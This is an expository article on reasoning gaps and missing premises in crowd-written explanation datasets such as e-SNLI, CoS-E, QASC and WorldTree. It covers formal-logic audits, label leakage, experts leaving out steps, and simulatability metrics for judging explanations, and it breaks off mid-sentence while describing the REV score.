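# Reasoning gaps in human-written explanations and their effect on training language models

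## What is an explanation annotation, and what is a reasoning gap in one?

Language models learn to predict and produce text from very large numbers of examples. For many tasks, each example comes with a label, which is the correct answer, such as "option C" on a multiple-choice question. A person usually supplies the label. In some datasets, a person also writes a sentence or more saying why the label is right. That text is an explanation annotation, or explanation for short, and many papers call it a rationale. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, counted 65 datasets with explanations. Researchers collect explanations to give models more to learn from than answers alone, to teach models to justify their output, and to have a standard for judging the justifications that models write.

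People tend to write brief explanations and often skip steps. A reasoning gap is a point where the next statement, or the label, does not follow from the input and the explanation so far unless the reader supplies a missing step.

Each item in such a dataset has three parts: an input x, a label y and an explanation r. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) define r as what a person would write in answer to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" That person is most often a crowd worker, paid for small tasks on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and sometimes a student, a researcher or a domain expert. Often the writer sees x and y together and has to explain a label that somebody else chose. This works only if the writer agrees with the label. If not, Wiegreffe and Marasović warn, the explanation "may be at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

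The simplest kind of explanation is a highlight, which consists only of words the annotator selects from the input. Free text is not limited to those words, so the annotator can add facts from outside the input. Structured explanations fall between the two, because the annotator writes ordinary sentences but must follow a set form, such as a chain of facts. A highlight cannot explain some labels. When the task is to spot personal attacks in online comments, for example, a comment is labeled "no attack" because it lacks offensive words, so the annotator has nothing to highlight.

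### Five datasets

Five collections come up again and again in research on the quality of explanations. Crowd workers produced all of them except WorldTree.

The largest dataset is *e-SNLI*, for which Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had 6,325 Mechanical Turk workers explain the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes the label as recording whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true ("entailment"), maybe true ("neutral") or definitely false ("contradiction"). Workers first highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote a self-contained explanation using them. For entailment pairs, they had to justify every part of the hypothesis that the premise did not already contain. In one contradiction pair, a race dog runs on the track in the premise and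 around its yard in the hypothesis, and the worker wrote, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

CoS-E covers everyday multiple-choice questions from an existing test called CommonsenseQA. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected 8,560 explanations for its first version and 10,962 for a later one. A single Mechanical Turk worker wrote each explanation after seeing the correct answer, and had to use at least four words. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The answer is "have fun" and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

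For ECQA, crowd workers wrote new explanations for the same 10,962 questions under stricter rules, which required them to account for the wrong options as well as the right one. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) reproduces a short example. The question is what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The options include "meow" and "see king", and the explanation is "A cat can meow but cannot see the king."

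In *QASC*, the explanation came before the question. Khot, Clark and colleagues (2019) gave each crowd worker one science fact, had the worker find a second in a collection of 17 million sentences, and asked for a question that needed both. The dataset has 9,980 school-science questions with eight answer options each. For example, the facts "Differential heating of air produces wind" and "Wind is used for producing electricity" together explain why the answer to "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?" is electricity production.

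Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) wrote the explanations in the small *WorldTree* dataset themselves. The dataset covers 1,680 elementary-school exam questions, with explanations averaging 6.3 sentences each. The explanation for which characteristic would best help a tree survive a forest fire (thick bark) includes sentences as basic as "A tree is a kind of living thing."

### Gaps between the explanation and the label

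To say exactly when something is missing, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, turn each triple into an argument. For an entailment pair, the premise sentence and the explanation become the premises, and the hypothesis becomes the conclusion. For a multiple-choice question, the explanation and any background sentences in the question are the premises, and the conclusion is the question with the right answer filled in. Letting y stand for that conclusion, the explanation has a gap when

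x, r ⊭ y

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and a stroke through the symbol negates it. A missing premise is an unstated fact or rule m that makes the conclusion follow when added, so that x, r, m ⊨ y. The scheme fits "neutral" pairs badly because the writer has to show that something does not follow. Valentino and colleagues left those pairs out.

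A reasoning gap can be so small that hardly any reader would notice it, as in one WorldTree item. The question is which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. According to the explanation, seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. Valentino and colleagues put this into formal logic and found that the answer does not follow. First, the environment must affect *only* acquired characteristics, which they were willing to grant as loose English. Second, the question is about *changes in* the environment, while the explanation is about the environment itself. The explanation needs another sentence saying that the environment affects whatever a change in the environment affects.

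In one example from e-SNLI, the premise is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck", the hypothesis is "A man is touching a truck", and the label is entailment. The worker's explanation was "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it."

Feng and Hunter (2024), in *Identification of Entailment and Contradiction Relations for Natural Language Argumentation*, translated both sentences into propositional logic without the explanation and compared the parts. The man and the truck appear in both sentences, but touching appears only in the hypothesis. The closest match in the premise is leaning over, which is a different symbol. So the premise does not entail the hypothesis, although common sense suggests that it should.

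With the explanation added, the hypothesis follows at once, since the explanation is a conditional that leads straight to it. But that trick works for every argument, good or bad. Anyone can restore validity by adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", an old objection in argumentation theory that Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, recount. (An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion.) The truck explanation has nearly this form. It joins the two sentences with "implies" and gives no reason why leaning over a thing means touching it. Written out, the reasoning would run:

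1. A man leans over a pickup truck. (premise)
2. Someone who leans over a vehicle rests part of the body on it. (unstated)
3. Whoever rests part of the body on a thing is touching it. (unstated)
4. A pickup truck is a truck. (unstated, and trivial)
5. So a man is touching a truck. (hypothesis)

The argument depends on line 2, which is doubtful because a person can lean over the bed of a truck to look inside without touching it. The label rests on what usually happens, but the explanation omits this. A charitable reader could take the worker's sentence as a general rule about people and trucks, which would make the argument valid but leave the rule doubtful. Either way, entailment alone is too easy a test, because an explanation can pass it by only asserting the link from x to y, and that should not count as closing the gap. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore also require a reconstructed premise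 to fit a recognized pattern of reasoning, such as argument from cause to effect. Valentino and colleagues require it to be reasonable, which is a looser standard.

How much an explanation must spell out also depends on its reader. Jansen and colleagues set out four levels for the thick-bark question. A teacher needs only the fact that bark is a protective covering. A fourth-grader also needs to know that thicker objects resist damage better, and a five-year-old that fire harms trees. An explanation from first principles must also state that protecting a living thing is good for its survival. They aimed for a level between the last two, because writing from first principles proved too laborious. Strict entailment is the most demanding standard on this scale, and an explanation that fails it may still be complete for an adult.

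### Gaps between the steps of a solution

*Mind the Gap* (2025) defines a gap in a worked solution to a mathematics problem. It treats the solution as a sequence s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the question, and V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) is true when the move from one step to the next is sufficiently detailed and logically sound. A gap, or "thought leap", exists wherever V is false. Closing it means inserting one or more steps between sₖ and sₖ₊₁ so that V holds for every move between them. In the paper's example, a solution about dice invokes the pigeonhole principle (if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two) without showing how it applies to dice, and uses the number 15 without deriving it.

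The definition leaves V to judgement. It also covers only neighbouring steps, but a mathematician may rely on a line from half a page earlier. A more sensible test is whether everything written so far supports the next step.

### What a gap is not

A reasoning gap is different from a false statement. If the e-SNLI worker had written "Every man in an orange vest is touching a truck," the premise and explanation would entail the hypothesis, leaving no gap, but the explanation would be absurd. The argument about the bean plants can have a gap even if every sentence in it is true.

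Irrelevance is a different fault. For the question about what a cat can do, the CoS-E explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", which is true but irrelevant to meowing. Wiegreffe and Marasović found a sentence about rivers flowing through valleys attached to 529 different CoS-E questions, probably by one annotator. Valentino and colleagues classify such cases separately, as "no discernible argument", and reserve "missing plausible premise" for arguments that one reasonable added premise would fix.

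Leakage is easier to confuse with reasoning. An explanation leaks when a reader can guess the label from it without reasoning. Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on only the e-SNLI explanations, without the premise or hypothesis, and it predicted the right label 96.83% of the time. The phrasing helps because "implies" points to entailment and "just because … doesn't mean" points to neutral. In the first version of CoS-E, 58% of the explanations contain the correct answer.

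An explanation can leak the label and leave out all of the reasoning. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reproduces a CoS-E explanation for a question about waiting in a reception area, where the correct answer is "people". The explanation, "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area", is the question with the answer put in, so it reveals the right option without showing why it is right. The truck explanation has the same two faults. The same paper describes QuaRTz, a dataset whose explanations supply some of the reasoning without giving away the answer. For a question about whether a box of feathers is lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, QuaRTz supplies the rule that a given volume of a denser substance weighs more. The reader still has to add that bricks are denser than feathers.

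Finally, an explanation can be complete but unfaithful. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, call a model's explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its decision. The same distinction applies to people. The e-SNLI workers received the label before writing their explanations, so even a flawless argument from one of them might not describe how anyone chose that label. An explanation can also be faithful but contain no reasoning, as may be true of "it looked that way to me".

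### How explanations enter training

An explanation can serve as extra input to a model. Rajani and colleagues joined the question, the explanation and one answer option into a single string, and trained BERT, a model often used to classify text, to score the option. New questions come without a human explanation, so at test time the model must either go without one or use one written by another model, and they tried both. Leakage is most harmful in this setup. Hase and Bansal point out that if the model simply gets the label from the explanation, a person has in effect done the labelling, and researchers may mistake that for an improvement in the model.

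Another way is to have the model generate the explanation along with the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to do both by minimizing a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α · L(label) + (1 − α) · L(explanation)

The weight α keeps the explanation error, which adds up over every word, from outweighing the label error. A value of 0.6 gave the best accuracy on held-out data. This network produced the label first and then the explanation. In a variant, one network wrote an explanation and a separate network predicted the label from that explanation alone, so the second network could not use anything the explanation left out.

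The third use treats the explanation as a worked solution to imitate, and it is the usual one for mathematics. The method is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model to reproduce given example texts. The model receives the problem x and then the solution, cut into tokens t₁, …, tₙ (words or pieces of words). At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the problem and the part of the solution that comes before. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the tokens in the example more probable, which amounts to maximizing

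Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ)

Rajani and colleagues used an objective of this form to teach a model to write explanations like those in CoS-E. *Mind the Gap* uses supervised fine-tuning on two collections of worked mathematics solutions, with 395,000 and 859,000 examples. A model trained this way responds to a new problem by writing a similar worked solution that ends with an answer.

That sum does not measure whether a step follows from the steps before it. If the expert worked out a line between sₖ and sₖ₊₁ but didn't write it down, the line adds no term to the sum, and training makes the same jump from sₖ to sₖ₊₁ more probable.

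## How often do people leave out a needed step, and why?

Valentino and colleagues counted gaps in explanations from WorldTree, QASC and e-SNLI by translating each one into formal logic. Averaged over the three datasets, 58% of the explanations did not prove their answers. For 26%, one reasonable extra premise would have completed the proof. The remaining 32% contained a mistake in logic or no recognizable argument.

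### Checking explanations with formal logic

Two researchers in computational linguistics did the checking. They set out each item as premises and a conclusion, then rewrote every sentence in first-order logic, a notation with symbols for "all", "some", "not" and "if". They treated verbs as events, so that "the environment affects a trait" became "there is an event of affecting, which the environment brings about and the trait undergoes". With everything spelled out like this, it is harder to slide from one claim to a similar one without noticing. Finally they decided whether the conclusion followed, and gave one of five verdicts:

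- Valid and non-redundant: the conclusion follows, and the proof uses every premise. One e-SNLI worker got from playing the violin to playing an instrument with "A violin is an instrument."
- Valid, but with redundant premises: the conclusion follows, but the proof does not need all the premises, or the explanation just repeats the conclusion. To show that people are bandaging an injured head, a worker wrote, "People are bandaging an injured head wound."
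- Missing plausible premise: the conclusion does not follow, but would if the writer had added something reasonable. An argument about heights might need the rule that if two people are equally tall and one is shorter than a third, so is the other.
- Logical error: the writer seems to have confused "some" with "all" or "and" with "or", or turned an "if" around. A QASC explanation puts chordates in the group of vertebrates because both have a closed circulatory system, but sharing a trait does not place one group inside another. (Vertebrates are in fact a kind of chordate.)
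- No discernible argument: no obvious premise would rescue the explanation, and it contains no simple logical mistake.

The bean-plant item from WorldTree received the third verdict. With the forgotten premise restored, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a change in a bean plant's environment affects its seed type.
2. Whatever a change in the environment affects, the environment affects. (forgotten premise)
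3. So the environment affects seed type.
4. The environment affects only acquired characteristics. (explanation, read charitably)
5. So seed type is an acquired characteristic.
6. But seed type is inherited, and no inherited characteristic is acquired. (explanation)
7. So the supposition in line 1 is false, and no change in the environment affects seed type.

Without line 2, nothing connects the supposition to the rest. Valentino and colleagues treat the premise as one the writer forgot, because WorldTree often includes general principles of this kind.

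The verdicts came out as follows, rounded to whole percentages, so that some columns do not add up exactly:

| Verdict | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and non-redundant | 12 | 18 | 31 | 20 |
| Valid, but redundant premises | 27 | 8 | 31 | 22 |
| Missing plausible premise | 39 | 22 | 18 | 26 |
| Logical error | 6 | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| No discernible argument | 16 | 35 | 10 | 20 |
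| All invalid | 61 | 75 | 37 | 58 |

WorldTree has the most missing premises even though researchers rather than crowd workers wrote it, so cheap labour cannot be the whole cause. Valentino and colleagues point to the questions, which need more complex reasoning than those in e-SNLI. A six-sentence explanation also has more places where a step can be left out than a one-sentence explanation.

QASC's format causes some of the missing steps. It allows exactly two facts, so a writer who saw the need for a third could not include it.

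e-SNLI has the highest share of valid explanations, 63%, but half of those are redundant. When the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, the worker has nothing to add and tends to repeat the conclusion. Such an explanation is valid but contains no reasoning.

Valentino and colleagues also checked whether explanations for multiple-choice questions ruled out the wrong options, since a valid explanation may support the right option without saying why the others are wrong. The annotators marked questions that had more than one plausible answer and an explanation that did not separate them. These made up 27% of the WorldTree sample and 49% of the QASC sample. QASC's builders generated wrong options automatically to mislead language models, and some turned out to be defensible. For example, the official answer to a question about what plants require for reproduction is "animals", but the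 options also include energy, nutrients and sunlight.

### How far to trust the count

The samples were small. Valentino and colleagues report drawing 100 explanations from each dataset, but their percentages match samples of 49 for WorldTree and 51 each for QASC and e-SNLI. WorldTree's 39% for missing premises was 38.78% before rounding, which is 19 out of 49 and is impossible with a sample of 100. If those sizes are right, 39 of the 151 explanations lacked a plausible premise. WorldTree's 39% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Its difference from e-SNLI's 18% is probably real, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

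The paper's text also gives QASC's invalid rate as 62.74%, but its table gives 74.51%. The table is right, because the percentages for its three invalid verdicts add up to 74.51%. The 62.74% figure is the share of e-SNLI explanations that were valid.

The e-SNLI figure covers only pairs with the label "entailment", so it says nothing about the contradiction and neutral pairs.

Both annotators judged 20 shared items to test how much the verdicts depended on who gave them. They agreed 70% of the time for WorldTree and QASC and 75% for e-SNLI. Two people giving verdicts at random, in the proportions shown in the table, would agree only about a quarter of the time. Some disagreement is inherent in the task. Walton, Reed and Macagno (2012) note in *Schemes and Enthymemes* that reasonable people can differ about what an argument's unstated assumptions are.

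An argument with a missing premise is especially hard to distinguish from no argument at all. For the question about plant reproduction, the explanation states that plants require seed dispersal and that animals probably disperse the seeds. The annotator labeled this "no discernible argument". Another annotator might have seen an argument that lacks one premise, that the plants have no other way to spread their seeds. That premise is false, since wind and water also carry seeds, but annotators could disagree about whether it is "plausible". If many of the QASC explanations with this label are like this one, the dataset's rate of missing premises could be well above 22%.

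Untrained judges would have agreed less. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) compares two groups who rated explanations from e-SNLI and two other datasets. Agreement among crowd workers was 0.139, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Research assistants who had studied examples of low, moderate and high quality and passed a test reached 0.721. Formal logic requires still more training and takes far longer, so Valentino and colleagues suggest using automatic theorem provers to speed up the work.

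### The e-SNLI team's own audit

Camburu and colleagues had already checked e-SNLI by a different standard when they built it. They drew 1,000 explanations at random and scored each from 0 to 1. An explanation that needed n arguments and gave k of them scored k/n, so one that justified only one of two new details in a hypothesis got 0.5.

They also gave no credit for explanations that only filled in a template, such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". They searched the whole dataset for text within a few edits of a known template and collected new explanations for the matches, which made up 11% of the total.

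The error rate was 19.55% for entailment pairs, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. Camburu and colleagues give an overall rate of 9.62%, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The three rates average about 12%, and the overall rate could be 9.62% only if fewer than a fifth of the sampled pairs were entailment pairs.

The paper gives two reasons for the high rate on entailment. First, workers "had an incentive to provide shorter inputs", so they often gave one argument where the pair needed several. Second, the hypothesis was often almost a subset of the premise, which tempted workers to repeat it as a statement.

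The scoring rules also explain part of the difference. Entailment pairs required a reason for every new part of the hypothesis, while one reason was enough for full marks on the other two labels. A worker who always gave exactly one good reason would get full marks on contradiction pairs but lose a half or two-thirds of the credit on many entailment pairs. We therefore can't conclude from the rates that people omit more when they explain entailment, because omissions lose more credit there.

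An explanation earns partial credit for including a needed reason, even if that reason is insufficient. The explanation about the man leaning over a pickup truck would probably score a full point because it mentions the one thing that needs explaining, although it doesn't say why leaning means touching. This scoring rule helps explain why Camburu and colleagues found fault with a fifth of the entailment explanations, while Valentino and colleagues found more than a third invalid.

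Some later dataset builders ask for even less. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErrNLI, for which four annotators wrote 1,933 explanations for about 500 sentence pairs. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. This check catches an explanation that argues for a different label, but an annotator who finds a missing step obvious will accept the explanation without it.

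### Leaving out what the reader already knows

The oldest explanation for missing premises is that people leave out what their audience can supply. Hitchcock traces this explanation to Aristotle in *The Problem of Missing Premises*. Aristotle noticed that public speakers seldom argue in complete syllogisms. He wrote that to show Doreius has won a contest with a crown as the prize, it is enough to say that he won at the Olympics, because everybody knows that Olympic victors receive a crown. Listeners with limited attention also prefer a short argument.

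Walton and Macagno (2005), in *Common Knowledge in Argumentation*, give a modern example. A food writer insists that *risi e bisi*, an Italian dish of rice and peas, is not a soup, because people eat it with a fork. The writer leaves out the premise that people eat soup with a spoon. Walton and Macagno stress that such premises are defeasible: they hold in general but can fail in a particular case. Cicero thought it too obvious to need proof that a man who was in Athens on the day of a murder in Rome could not have been at the scene, but today the man could have flown there. A writer who omits common knowledge assumes that the reader has it and that the case at hand is a normal one. In the truck example, the worker assumed that the man leaned in the usual way.

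The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers generally cooperate, and that this means saying as much as the exchange requires and no more, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains. Saying too much can mislead. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) points out that explaining something your listener already understands may signal that you think they don't understand it. Telling an adult that a pickup truck is a truck, for example, would sound odd or rude. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts the psychologist Denis Hilton's argument that Grice's rules apply to explanations because explaining is a kind of conversation.

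Some experimental evidence suggests that people fit their explanations to whoever is asking. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained the causes of mass murders on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. The students shaped their explanations to suit the researcher's presumed interests. However, the experiment concerns which causes people mention, not how many steps they skip.

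Camburu and colleagues' instructions for e-SNLI also encouraged workers to focus on the non-obvious elements and skip whatever the two sentences had in common. The researchers wanted each explanation to make sense on its own, but an adult judges what is obvious by imagining another adult. Some of the gaps that a logician finds in e-SNLI, such as the unstated fact that a pickup truck is a truck, are therefore there because workers did what the researchers asked.

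### Pay and effort

The evidence that crowd workers take shortcuts to save time is mostly indirect. Camburu and colleagues inferred an incentive to write less from what they saw, but they did not vary the pay to test this. The use of templates is consistent with the idea, since pasting two sentences into a template is about the fastest way to finish the task.

The automatic checks did little to discourage short answers, since one brief reason could pass them even when the pair needed more. The web page required at least three words or symbols, rejected copies of the premise or hypothesis, and made workers use half of the highlighted words along with some others.

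WorldTree suggests that better working conditions reduce some faults but not others. Its explanation writers could check one another's work, and only 6% of the sampled explanations contain a logical error, compared with 10% in e-SNLI and 18% in QASC. Yet they left out a plausible premise more often than the crowd workers who wrote the other two datasets. The datasets differ in too many ways for a reliable comparison, and WorldTree's 6% is only three of 49 explanations. Still, if low pay were the main cause of missing premises, WorldTree should have had the fewest.

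Even people who are not paid by the piece can leave out steps to save effort. Jansen and colleagues saved labour by not taking their explanations all the way back to first principles, and any explanation that stops earlier leaves some premises unstated.

### Steps that experts no longer notice

Some omissions are unintentional. With practice, a person stops carrying out a task step by step and does it automatically. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) explains that experts can therefore report less of what they did than novices can. Novices work deliberately, so each step leaves a trace in memory, while an expert's automatic steps leave little.

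Surgeons provide the clearest numbers. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, while a camera recorded them. The researchers compared what each expert said with a full list of 46 steps, which they had drawn up with the help of three other surgeons. On average the experts left out:

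- 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge (71%)
- 14 of the 27 actions (51%)
- 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73%)

They told learners how to carry out an action, as opposed to what to do, only 13% of the time.

The researchers then interviewed the same three experts using cognitive task analysis, a method of questioning that draws out knowledge people use without thinking about it. The experts described 44% of the steps before the prompting began and reached 66% with it, still leaving out a third. So they knew many of the steps they had skipped and could state them when asked the right question.

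Yates, Feldon and Clark, who teach the interviewing method, estimate that experts generally leave out about 70% of the decisions they make in a complex task. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats the figure for medical experts and attributes the omissions to knowledge that is mostly unconscious. Applying the 70% figure to written explanations would be a mistake. Three surgeons describing an operation are a small sample, and much of what they left out was what they did by hand or judged by eye. A person who writes a proof or a solution can also reread it and notice a missing step.

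Expertise can also lead a writer to misjudge the reader, as studies of mathematics teachers suggest. Nathan and colleagues describe a study in which 105 teachers ranked algebra and arithmetic problems by how hard their students would find them. Students who had taken a year of algebra solved fewer than 30% of the problems written as equations but more than half of those written in words. High school teachers expected the equations to be easier, and their ranking had a correlation of 0 with students' actual performance, compared with 0.73 for middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* reports a similar pattern among 48 people training to teach in secondary schools. Those with more advanced knowledge of mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems.

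The two studies of teachers show that people who know a subject well misjudge what is easy for people who don't, though neither study counted missing steps. Someone who misjudges this will leave out steps the reader needs. Every adult is an expert in this sense on everyday things such as trucks, hamburgers and cats. The bean-plant explanation leaves out the rule that a change in the environment acts through the environment, which most people have never had to put into words.

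### Knowing the answer but not the reason

All of these accounts assume that the writer knows the missing step. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, doubts this, because explaining a label requires deeper understanding than predicting it. Most drivers can predict that turning the key will start the car, but few can explain in detail why it does. Likewise, people know that they should not slap a stranger but might struggle to justify this with a theory of morality. Paying people more, or asking them for more detail, would not produce steps they do not know.

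Tan adds that people are poor at reporting their own thinking. Classic experiments by Nisbett and Wilson found that people's accounts of how they reached a judgement can be highly inaccurate. For example, someone who favours a university applicant because of race may sincerely cite grades. This problem concerns faithfulness rather than missing steps, but it means that annotators cannot simply introspect and write down the steps they took.

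Even people who fully understand a subject do not write out every deduction from axioms. Tan illustrates this with a made-up explanation of whether a text supports the claim that 1997 was the year of release of the album *No Way Out*. The text states that the album came out on July 1, 1997. Tan's explanation identifies what "it" refers to and what the date modifies, which is more care than most annotators would take, but it does not state that 1997 is a year or give the rules of logic it relies on. In Tan's view, all everyday explanations are incomplete in this way but can still be useful.

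Tan's argument is largely conceptual and draws on psychology. It does not measure how often annotators know a label but not the reason for it. Two bad explanations from e-SNLI illustrate the point, but the workers may have understood the reason and had nothing to add, because both hypotheses nearly copy their premises. In one, the premise is that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival, and the worker only repeated the hypothesis that they are attending a festival. In the other, the premise is that bikers are on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that they are on a stone road. The worker argued instead that there must be a bike competition.

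Someone has to go back and ask writers whether they couldn't state a missing step or chose not to, as the researchers did with the surgeons. The audits of e-SNLI and WorldTree judged finished text, so they cannot show which was the case.

### Is logical validity a fair demand?

Most arguments people make are not formally valid. *The Culture of Spoken Arguments* (Hitchcock, 2009) compared 37 arguments from radio and television phone-in programs around Hamilton, Canada, with 50 from scholarly books in a university library. About 10% of the spoken arguments were formally valid (Hitchcock's later chapter puts it at 7.7%), as were 6% of the scholarly ones. The 42% of annotated explanations that Valentino and colleagues found valid is high by comparison. Even without the redundant ones, the figure is 20%, more than three times the rate in scholarly books.

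Hitchcock concludes that the standard is at fault, because usually no premise is missing. People who work something out for themselves are not aware of leaving anything out, and they have no other audience to spare. The step from "today is Monday" to "tomorrow is Tuesday" relies on a rule for drawing conclusions, which is not an additional premise.

Hitchcock therefore proposes another test, which is to replace with variables whatever the reasons and the conclusion have in common, then judge whether the resulting general rule deserves acceptance, either always or for the most part. "It is raining, so there are clouds overhead" passes, because there are clouds overhead whenever it rains. By this test, 26% of the scholarly inferences and 38.5% of the spoken ones were bad. Hitchcock made these judgements alone and says that another person might well have reached different ones, but the contrast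 with the formal count is large. A sensible reader would accept most of the scholarly arguments that are formally invalid.

In another chapter, *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier objects that the demand for validity has no natural stopping point. Govier's example is a short passage in which two historians of science argue that, since common sense has changed since Voltaire's day, we should be suspicious when it seems obvious that fire is not a substance. Govier adds five premises to make the passage's two simple inferences valid, including the claim that what seems obvious depends on our common sense, and finds that even these may not be enough. Nobody would want to read the result, and the historians probably did not have all of it in mind.

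Walton and Reed (2005), in *Argumentation schemes and enthymemes*, take a middle position, which suits these datasets better than either extreme. They find that some incomplete arguments are best repaired with deductive logic, while others need patterns of reasoning that allow exceptions. The bean-plant question is of the first kind, because its explanation uses general rules about inherited and acquired traits, and adding the missing premise completes a proof. The truck pair is of the second kind. Its rule is only usually true and so supports "probably", but the label "entailment" means "definitely true". No true and relevant premise will make the conclusion certain, and the label is as much at fault as the explanation.

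A proof checker has no background knowledge and needs every premise, but an adult reader of WorldTree needs very few of the missing ones stated. If the reader supplies every plausible premise that Valentino and colleagues found missing, the average share of failed explanations drops from 58% to 32%, with 22% for WorldTree, 53% for QASC and 20% for e-SNLI. The e-SNLI figure matches the error rate that Camburu and colleagues found for entailment pairs by their own method, although with 51 explanations the match may be luck.

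Valentino and colleagues did not grade how serious each missing premise was, so their 26% includes both the rule about changes in the environment, which hardly any reader would need stated, and premises that a learner could not do without.

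## How can the gap between an explanation and its label be measured?

Most researchers train a language model (the evaluator) to predict the label and compare how well it does with and without the explanation, because formal logic is too slow for a dataset with half a million explanations. The resulting scores measure how much an explanation helps that particular evaluator. They do not detect missing steps directly, because a missing step lowers the score only if the evaluator cannot infer it.

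### Simulatability

The simplest score is simulatability. The evaluator predicts the label y from the input x alone, then from x together with the explanation r, and the score is the difference in accuracy:

simulatability = Acc(y | x, r) − Acc(y | x)

For human-written explanations, simulatability measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the label. If the observer's accuracy rises from 60% without the explanation to 90% with it, simulatability is 30 points. The term comes from research on explaining models, in which an observer tries to predict ("simulate") a model's answer.

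A model has to be trained to use explanations before it can be used to evaluate them. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on inputs and explanations joined into one text. They hid either the input or the explanation in some training examples so that the same model could later answer from both or from either one alone. When nothing was hidden during training, the model relied too heavily on explanations and did badly when given only the input.

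An explanation can raise a simulatability score just by leaking the label. For the CoS-E question about a reception area, the one-word explanation "people" could raise the evaluator's accuracy as much as a good argument would. The score also doesn't rise when the evaluator can already answer the question, however complete the explanation is.

### Adjusting for leakage

To control for leakage, Hase and colleagues split the examples into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the evaluator can predict the label from it without seeing the input. For each example i, let dᵢ be +1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is then

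LAS = ½ · (average dᵢ over leaking examples + average dᵢ over non-leaking examples)

An invented dataset of ten questions shows how the adjustment can change the verdict. One question is what someone might take on a long walk, and the answer is "water". Annotator A usually restates the answer: "Someone might take water on a long walk." Annotator B usually gives a reason: "Walking makes people thirsty." From the questions alone, the evaluator gets six of the ten right. With explanations, it does as follows:

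| Explanations | Number | Right from x | Right from x and r | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, leaking | 8 | 4 | 8 | +50 |
| A, not leaking | 2 | 2 | 1 | −50 |
| B, leaking | 5 | 4 | 5 | +20 |
| B, not leaking | 5 | 2 | 3 | +20 |

A's explanations raise the total from six to nine, which is a simulatability of 30 points. B's raise it to eight, which is 20 points, so A looks like the better explainer. But B scores higher on LAS, with (20 + 20)/2 = 20 compared with (50 − 50)/2 = 0 for A.

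The adjustment is crude, however. A's restatements still score 50 points within their group, and LAS only limits that group to half the total weight. The other half of A's score depends on two questions, and if the evaluator had answered both correctly with the explanations, A's LAS would be 25, higher than B's. If A had restated the answer all ten times, its simulatability would be 40 points and its LAS would be undefined, because there would be no non-leaking group to average.

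Real datasets are close to that extreme. The T5 evaluator could predict the label from the explanation alone for about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI. The other 3% or so of e-SNLI explanations, roughly 300 in the test set, therefore count for half of the LAS. Human explanations had a LAS of 14.7 ± 3.8 points on CoS-E and 4.3 ± 2.0 on e-SNLI.

The leakage test also flags explanations that do not give the answer away. Both tasks had three options, so an evaluator that learned nothing from an explanation would still guess right a third of the time, and the explanation would then count as leaking. Valid reasons can also count as leaks. In one e-SNLI contradiction pair, the premise has a girl running and the hypothesis has a boy. A model explained the label with "A girl is not a boy", which is a good reason, but the evaluator could guess "contradiction" from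 it. B's remark about thirst would probably leak "water" in the same way. Hase and colleagues accept this because they expect good explanations to leak more often than not. Crowd workers seem to agree, since leakage was the best predictor of a high rating when they judged the quality of explanations.

### Comparing with an empty restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, deal with restatements by making one the baseline. For each example they generate a sentence b that merges the input and the label and adds nothing else, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train one evaluator, g′, to predict the label from b, and another, g, to predict it from b and the explanation together. The score is

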